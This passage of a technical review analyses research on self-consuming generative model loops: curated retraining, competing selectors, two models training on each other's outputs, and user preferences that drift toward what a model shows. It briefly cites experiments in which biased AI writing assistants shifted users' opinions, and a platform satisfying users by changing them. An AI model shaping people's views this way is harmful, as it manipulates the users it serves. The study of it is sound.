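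In another test, the researchers measured how far the shares deviated from the proportional solution. The mean squared error was 0.017 with the centres 1 apart and 0.00005 with the centres 2 apart. Some other checks are hard to interpret because the published numbers conflict. According to the text, the logarithm of the outside share falls by between 1.3 and 13.6 per round, faster for more distant centres, but the accompanying table gives about 0.57 to 0.59 for all distances. A table meant to confirm the leakage bounds has identical entries for distances 2 and 4, although leakage should fall with distance.

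For images, the researchers repeated Ferbach and colleagues' setup on CIFAR-10 for 25 rounds, with each preference favouring one class. The last column gives the entropy as an equivalent number of equally common classes.

| Selection | Fréchet inception distance | Entropy of classes | Equivalent number of classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One preference | 100.0 | 0.032 | 1.0 |
| Two, split 30/70 | 83.2 | 0.036 | 1.0 |
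| Two, split 40/60 | 80.2 | 0.791 | 2.2 |
| Two, split 50/50 | 77.6 | 1.098 | 3.0 |
| Five, equal | 35.9 | 1.687 | 5.4 |

Using more preferences does improve the results, but part of the improvement comes from the measure used. The Fréchet inception distance gets worse when the classes are unequal, so a selector that favours five classes has an advantage over one that favours a single class, even if the individual images are no better.

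The 30/70 row is more important for the theory. The minority made 30% of the selections, but its class almost disappeared from the images. With strong preferences, pools of 20 and an ideal loop, that class would have kept about 30% of the images, for an entropy of 0.61. The theory can explain the result only if the reward gap between the two classes was below about 1, or if small samples and imperfect training eliminated the minority's class. The proportional shares from the synthetic tests did not appear in the image experiment.

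The researchers also replaced the classifier with three learned models of image preferences (PickScore, ImageReward and the LAION aesthetic predictor). The Fréchet inception distance ended at 60 to 72 with one of them, 52 to 58 with two, and about 44 with all three. A reward's spread mostly survived only if the selection used that reward.

For text, they retrained a small GPT-2 model for 20 rounds with two target lengths. Its output lengths stayed more varied when the targets were further apart. They also retrained Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a language model from Alibaba, for 30 rounds on 500 responses per round, using one reward for helpfulness and one for safety. Selecting by either reward alone improved that quality and damaged the other, while an equal mixture kept both competitive. With the mixture, about 60% of the word pairs in the model's outputs were distinct, compared with 47% to 49% for the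 single rewards, and perplexity on held-out text rose by about 6 points instead of 8 to 9.

This last experiment is the closest to practice, but it does not test the two-basin theorem. An answer can be both helpful and safe, so a good compromise exists and the model's outputs need not split into two kinds.

### A deviating reward that changes every round

F contains r~, so a group that changes its reward every round also changes F. Each round still raises that round's F, but the next round may undo the gain, and the loop need not converge. Suppose a fifth of the users always choose the bad output in odd rounds and select honestly in even ones. In the two-output example with large pools, the share of good outputs eventually alternates between 77% and 90%.

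The honest selections still provide a guarantee, because they alone multiply the probability of x\* by (1 − φ) · e^{r(x\*)}/E_t[e^r]. If x\* beats every other output by at least Δ, its long-run share cannot stay below

((1 − φ) · e^Δ − 1) / (e^Δ − 1)

whatever the group does from round to round. For Δ = 1, this is 68% at φ = 0.2 and 53% at φ = 0.3, and it remains positive up to φ = 0.63. Users who always choose the bad output in the two-output example bring the share down to exactly this level, so changing tactics cannot push it any lower in the long run. But the guarantee disappears as Δ approaches zero, and it therefore offers little when many outputs are almost as good as the best.

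### Two selectors in sequence

In a mixed loop, each selection follows one of two rewards, but in many products the same output has to pass both. A company filters the data its model learns from, and users then decide which of the new model's outputs to share. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2025) studied this arrangement in *The Alignment Game* before turning to mixtures, and they call the two selectors the Owner and the Public.

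If pools are large and each selector draws on what the other has kept, one full cycle multiplies the probability of x by e^{r_O(x)} and then by e^{r_P(x)}, apart from normalisation. The two rewards add:

p_t(x) ∝ p_0(x) · e^{t · (r_O(x) + r_P(x))}

When the selectors act in sequence, in any order, the loop converges to the outputs with the highest sum of rewards. For the two outputs with rewards (1, 0) and (0, 1), both sums are 1, so a model that starts with 10% good outputs stays at 10%. Mixed selection with φ = 0.5 would bring it to 50%. A compromise output that gets the same reward from both selectors wins if that reward exceeds 0.5 in sequence or 0.62 under mixing. A selector in a sequence can also veto an output by giving it a very low reward, which no group can do in a mixture.

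Falahati and colleagues distinguish three cases. In the first, the Owner and the Public have the same favourite outputs, and the model converges to them. In the second, their favourites partly overlap, and only the shared ones remain. Both results agree with maximising the sum of the rewards, because an output that maximises both rewards also maximises their sum.

In the third case, the Owner's and the Public's favourites don't overlap. According to the theorem, the Owner's favourites survive and the Public only chooses among them, but this does not follow if the rewards add. Suppose the Owner gives two outputs rewards of 1 and 0.9, and the Public gives them 0 and 1. By the theorem, the first output should win, but the sums are 1 and 1.9, so each cycle multiplies the odds in favour of the second by 2.46. If the Public's selections did not feed back into the Owner's next pool, the Owner would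 prevail, but then the Public would have no influence even among the Owner's favourites.

The experiments do not resolve this. In one, each selector preferred points inside a circle in the plane, and the reward fell with distance outside it. When the circles did not overlap, the model settled in the part of the Owner's circle nearest the Public's. The two rewards sum to −1 at the point of each circle nearest the other, so the Owner's advantage probably came from details of the procedure, such as the way selected points accumulated in the dataset. In a test with GPT-2, the Public preferred outputs of 5 to 6 words, and the outputs settled at about 4. The paper gives the Owner's range as 1 to 3 words in one place and 3 to 4 in another. If the first is correct, 4 words is a compromise outside both ranges, which contradicts the theorem.

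The paper's claim that neither selector can gain by misrepresenting its preferences is also false if rewards add. An Owner who multiplies its rewards of 1 and 0.9 by 20 changes the sums from 1 and 1.9 to 20 and 19, so its favourite wins.

Falahati and colleagues' main result is an impossibility theorem for repeated selection under the Bradley-Terry rule. They argue that when the two selectors have different favourites, no such procedure can preserve both selectors' favourites, give both equal influence, and reach a result that does not depend on the starting model. Mixed selection with φ = 0.5 does all three in the two-output example. It ends at 50% for each output from any start that includes both, and swapping the two rewards does not change the result. The theorem can therefore hold at most for selectors who act in sequence, and the mixture that the same researchers analysed in 2026 avoids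 it.

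## 2026: several models, and preferences that change with what people see

Every loop so far has had one model and a true reward that stays the same from round to round. Two papers from Ohio State University each drop one of these assumptions. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two models that train on each other's outputs. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies one model whose users gradually come to like what it shows them.

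### Two models that train on each other's outputs

Captioning models write text for images on the web, and image generators later train on these pairs. If the captioning model also learns from generated images, the two models form a loop. Let θ and ψ be their parameters. In each round, both models train on a mixture of real data, unselected outputs and outputs that users have selected under the Bradley-Terry rule. The outputs can come from the model itself or from the other one. If P and Q are the two training mixtures, the update is

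θ_{t+1} = the θ with the lowest average loss on P(θ_t, ψ_t)

ψ_{t+1} = the ψ with the lowest average loss on Q(θ_t, ψ_t)

At a stable point, retraining changes neither model. Whether the loop reaches one depends on three constants for each model: how far its training data move when the parameters change (ε), how strongly the gradient of its loss reacts to a change in the data (L), and how sharply the loss curves around its minimum (γ). Write u for Lε/γ in one model and v for the same quantity in the other. The convergence condition of Zhang and colleagues then reduces to

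3u + v < 1 and u + 3v < 1

For two similar models, u and v must both be below 1/4. Real data do not change with the models, so a larger share of real data lowers u and v, and a large enough share always satisfies the condition. The theorem assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks do not have.

### Self-influence and cross-influence

Each model has its own users and its own fixed reward. Let J_θ be the average reward of model θ's outputs on a set of test inputs, measured at the stable point, and let h be the curated share of its training data. Self-influence is the rate at which J_θ changes as h rises. Cross-influence is the rate at which J_ψ, the other model's average reward, changes with the same h. Zhang and colleagues derive

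self-influence = 1/(1 − h) · ⟨∇J_θ, S g⟩

cross-influence = 1/(1 − h) · ⟨∇J_ψ, S′ C g⟩

The vector g is the direction in which the curated data alone would push θ, and ∇J_θ is the direction that raises the reward fastest. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when two directions are less than 90° apart. The matrix S converts the initial push into the final shift of the stable point, which includes the effects of the two models on each other. C translates a change in θ into a change in ψ, and S′ plays the same role for ψ as S does for θ.

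Curation can therefore backfire if the curated data push the model in the wrong direction, for instance because many of them come from a model with different users. Even if the data push it in the right direction, the other model may change in response and reverse the effect.

### The smallest case

The second mechanism is easiest to see in a linear system. Let θ describe the captions and ψ the images:

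θ = W_1 ψ + a · h

ψ = W_2 θ

Here a is the effect of curated captions, and the matrices W_1 and W_2 describe what each model picks up from the other. The sensitivity matrix is

S = (I − W_1 W_2)^{−1} = I + W_1 W_2 + (W_1 W_2)² + …

where the series holds if the loop converges. The first term is the direct effect of curation, and each later term adds one more trip through the image model and back.

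If captions and images have only one feature, W_1 and W_2 are plain numbers and S is 1/(1 − W_1 W_2). The loop converges only if W_1 W_2 lies between −1 and 1. S is then positive, so the image model can amplify or dampen the effect of curation on the captions but cannot reverse it. A product of 0.5 doubles the effect, and a product of −0.5 reduces it to two thirds.

Two features are enough for a reversal. Suppose captions vary in accuracy and vividness, and the reward depends only on accuracy. Curation adds 1 to accuracy and 2 to vividness. Each unit of vividness in the captions lowers the accuracy of the image model's output by 0.8, and the caption model adopts the accuracy of the images it trains on. In the first round, caption accuracy rises by 1. Image accuracy then falls by 1.6, so the next captions have an accuracy of 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, which is lower than at the start even though users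 selected more accurate captions. Vividness stays at 2, so the system is now at its stable point.

Zhang and colleagues' own example has the same structure, with a self-influence proportional to −0.5, but its loop never reaches the stable point. With their matrices, each pass through both models multiplies part of any deviation from that point by −1.64, so the models keep moving further away.

The convergence condition mostly rules out this kind of reversal. It keeps the product of u and v below 1/16, so in the linear system the feedback can turn the effect of curation by at most 3.6°. Curation could then backfire only if its direction were already almost at right angles to the improving one, with a cosine below 1/16. In the caption example the cosine is 0.45, and the reversal happens because the coupling is much stronger than the condition allows, although that loop still converges. Zhang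 and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees a benefit from more curation, but it always requires a cosine above 0.71, far higher than weakly coupled linear models need.

The reversal also requires each model to influence the other. Developers often train one language model on the filtered outputs of another, as in Stanford's Alpaca. If the model that supplies the data is never trained on its successor's outputs, W_1 is zero for the supplier and curation affects its alignment just as it would in isolation, though the successor's alignment may still get worse.

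### Experiments with two models

In a linear simulation with 24 parameters per model, Zhang and colleagues varied the coupling strength. The curated data pointed in an improving direction for both models at every strength. With weak coupling, more curation of one model raised both rewards. With strong coupling, it still raised that model's reward but lowered the other's. This confirms the formula for cross-influence, but a model's own alignment reversed only in some of its dimensions, not in the total.

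The image experiment used two diffusion models on CIFAR-10 with conflicting rewards, one for warm colours and one for cool. In each of 54 rounds, both models trained on 8,000 images, half real and half curated. The researchers then added 2,000 curated images to the warm model's data, which raised its curated share from 50% to 60%, and compared the final rewards.

The extra curation raised the warm model's reward when at most 30% of that model's curated images came from the cool model, but lowered it in one setting where the share was larger. When both models took most of their curated images from each other (70% and 80%), both ended with low rewards, and the extra curation had little effect.

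The simplest explanation for the fall is that the data pushed training in the wrong direction, because adding curated images also meant adding images from a model that was learning to make cool ones. Zhang and colleagues give the same explanation, but they did not measure the directions in these networks because such estimates are unreliable for large models. The extra images also lowered the share of real images from 50% to 40%, so the comparison changes two things at once. Many outputs degenerated into blurry, nearly uniform patches of colour, which scored well under the rewards. The researchers describe the runs as stress tests and existence proofs.

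A test with two small language models gave a different result. One model summarised long articles and the other paraphrased short texts, and each trained only on the other's data. Each model's reward on its own task hardly changed, but its behaviour on the other model's inputs changed. Zhang and colleagues call this preference domain mismatch. A developer who tests a model only on its intended task could miss a large effect of training on another model's data.

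### Preferences that follow the model

Wei and colleagues return to a single model and let its users change. They cite experiments in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's opinions on the topic they were writing about. In their theory, every output x has a feature vector f(x) of length 1, which might describe its subject or style. A vector w_t describes what users prefer in round t, and the reward is the inner product of the two, r_t(x) = ⟨w_t, f(x)⟩. Users choose by the Bradley-Terry rule with τ · r_t(x) as the reward, where τ measures how decisive they are. In the notation used so far, the coupled equations are

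p_{t+1}(x) = α · p_ref(x) + (1 − α) · p_t(x) · H_t(x)

w_{t+1} = (1 − β) · w_t + β · (average of f over the outputs of p_{t+1})

H_t is the usual selection factor, computed with the current reward. The number β sets how quickly preferences move towards the average output.

Suppose a model's output is 60% cats and 40% dogs. Its users slightly prefer dogs, with a reward of 0.55 for dogs and 0.45 for cats. Cats and dogs share no features, τ is 1, pools are large and the developer adds no reference data. The table shows the share of cats for three values of β.

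| Round | Fixed preferences (β = 0) | Slow change (β = 0.05) | Fast change (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 57.6% | 57.6% | 57.6% |
| 5 | 47.6% | 50.1% | 68.9% |
| 10 | 35.6% | 42.5% | 96.8% |
| 20 | 16.9% | 19.2% | over 99.9% |
| 30 | 6.9% | 0.9% | over 99.9% |

The model initially produces mostly cats, while users initially prefer dogs, so the same initial preferences can lead to opposite results depending on how fast they change. If preferences change slowly, dogs overtake cats in the model's output before users come to prefer cats, and the users' growing taste for dogs then speeds up the shift. If preferences change fast, users see mostly cats in the first round and prefer them by the end of it. From then on, selection and exposure both favour cats.

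Wei and colleagues prove that the process can settle on any one output. For example, if the model makes only cats and the users' preference vector equals the features of a cat, the equations leave both unchanged. An exact balance between cats and dogs is also an equilibrium, but any imbalance grows.

The "winner lock-in" theorem gives demanding starting conditions under which one output is certain to win. For outputs with no shared features, τ = 5 and large pools, the winner must already make up more than 87.5% of the model's outputs, and the users' preferences must lie within a distance of 0.25 of its features. With pairs instead of large pools, the required share is above 99.99%. The theorem therefore proves that a dominant output stays dominant under these conditions, but not that every loop produces one.

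### Lock-in experiments

The experiments started far outside these conditions and still ended with a dominant class. An image generator for CIFAR-10 initially produced about 10% aeroplanes, and the simulated users wanted only aeroplanes. After 20 rounds without reference data, more than 95% of its images showed aeroplanes. The same model moved towards cats when users wanted cats. GPT-2, trained on news texts, produced over 90% sports texts after ten rounds when users preferred sports. A second type of image generator changed more slowly, reaching 58% to 59% aeroplanes after ten rounds in three runs.

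But these runs provide little evidence about changing preferences. The main experiments used β = 0.01, so in 20 rounds preferences could move at most 18% of the way towards what the model showed. The class that came to dominate was the one users had preferred from the start, as Ferbach and colleagues' theorem predicts for a fixed reward. In a run with β = 0.3, users' preference for aeroplanes first weakened, because they saw all ten classes, and then recovered as aeroplanes became more common. None of the reported runs began with a model that favoured one class and users who favoured another, the case where the new theory predicts a different outcome.

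### How much reference data removes the dependence on the start

With enough reference data, the coupled update becomes a contraction, as it does under fixed preferences, and every start leads to the same model and the same preferences. Wei and colleagues prove this under the condition

(1 − α) · (L_p + 2L_w) < 1

where L_p = 2e^{2τ}(2 + e^{2τ}) bounds the effect of a change in the model and L_w = 2τe^{4τ} the effect of a change in preferences.

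Because these constants are so large, the condition requires more than 99.7% reference data for τ = 1. For τ = 5, the value in the experiments, at most about one in ten billion training examples could be curated outputs. Even when τ is close to zero and users choose almost at random, the condition requires 83% reference data.

The real threshold can be much lower. In the example with cats and dogs, with equal shares of both in the reference data, a direct calculation shows that the loop has a single equilibrium exactly when

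α ≥ τ / (τ + 2)

This threshold is one third for τ = 1 and 71% for τ = 5, whatever the value of β. Below it, the outcome still depends on where the loop starts. With τ = 1 and 20% reference data, for example, the share of cats ends at either 81% or 19%. With ten equally common classes and τ = 5, a setting that resembles the image experiments, equilibria that favour one class exist up to a reference share of about 57%.

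Wei and colleagues ran two tests with 90% reference data, one with users who initially wanted aeroplanes and one with users who initially wanted cats. In both runs, the classes stayed close to equally common. The models had become similar, but the two groups of users still wanted different things, because the original preference still made up 82% of each preference vector after 20 rounds with β = 0.01. Wei and colleagues' interpretation, that the runs converged to a similar equilibrium, therefore holds only for the models.

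### Choosing the reference data

If the reference data determine where the loop ends, a developer can choose them to get a particular result. Wei and colleagues let the developer name features to protect, set a minimum level for each, and look for the cheapest reference data that guarantee those levels. Computing the equilibrium for every candidate would be difficult, so they use a worst-case bound instead. If the protected features are classes that do not overlap, the bound says

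α · p_ref(class) ≥ minimum share of that class

The reference data alone then supply the minimum, as they do under fixed preferences. This minimum does not depend on how preferences change or on whether the equilibrium is unique. For a given α, finding the cheapest reference distribution becomes a linear program, which computers solve quickly, and the developer repeats it for a range of values of α.

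In the main test, frogs, horses, ships and trucks each had to make up at least 8% of the images. Reference images of these classes cost 25 to 30 units each, compared with 1 unit for the cheapest classes. Users initially wanted aeroplanes. Each round used 5,000 training images.

| Reference data | Reference share α | Cost per round | Protected classes after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All classes equally | 50% | 41,000 | 5.9% to 7.7% |
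| All classes equally | 80% | 65,600 | 9.7% to 11.3% |
| Designed | 33% | 44,043 | 8.4% to 11.3% |

The designed data met all four minimums at two thirds of the cost of the equal mixture that also met them. Nearly all of that cost is unavoidable under the bound, because an 8% floor requires 400 images of each protected class per round, which together cost 44,000. The saving comes from not buying images of birds, deer or dogs, which are not protected classes. The choice of α matters much less, since a designed mixture with 80% reference data would cost 46,378.

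The floor depends on the model reproducing its training mixture, which GPT-2 did not do. With equal reference data, it generated only about 37.5% as much world news as the theory predicted, so the researchers raised the target in the linear program from 15% to 40% to compensate. The final share of world news was 14%, still below the 15% they wanted. An equal mixture with the same α gave 12%, and the designed data cost a third more than that mixture.

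### Which preferences count as the true reward

When preferences change, "the true reward" no longer has a single meaning. In the example with cats and dogs, the average reward starts at 0.49. If preferences change fast and cats win, the final average is 0.45 when measured by the users' initial preferences, the lowest value any model could reach, and 1.00 when measured by their final preferences, the highest possible.

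Wei and colleagues take no position on which standard is right, but their paper contains material for three readings.

*Present preferences* are what users want at the moment they choose. They determine every selection, and they are all that a platform measures when it surveys its users or counts their choices. People also have good reasons to change their tastes, and someone who has seen many pictures may judge them better than a beginner. But users end up wanting exactly what they get whether the loop ends with cats or dogs, so every lock-in gets the same perfect score, and the measure cannot be used to distinguish a good outcome from a bad one.

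*Initial preferences* avoid this problem because the model has not yet influenced them. Wei and colleagues list preference drift among the risks of the loop, and the experiments with biased writing assistants show why a developer might not want to count opinions that its own product produced. If initial preferences are the standard, selection in later rounds follows a deviating reward even though nobody is careless or hostile. But earlier influences shaped the initial preferences too, and always judging by them would make every later change of mind count as an error.

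The design of reference data follows the *neither* reading. The developer chooses which features must survive and guarantees a minimum of each, whatever users want now or wanted before. This protects variety without having to decide whose taste is authentic, but it lets the developer decide what to protect. Wei and colleagues call the method value-neutral and warn that a platform could use it to filter out content as well as preserve it, so they ask for transparency about which features it protects.

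Users' current preferences seem the weakest standard when used alone, because a platform can satisfy them by changing its users instead of its outputs. Comparing users with people who have not used the product would help distinguish the two, but it would not show whether a change in taste was an improvement.
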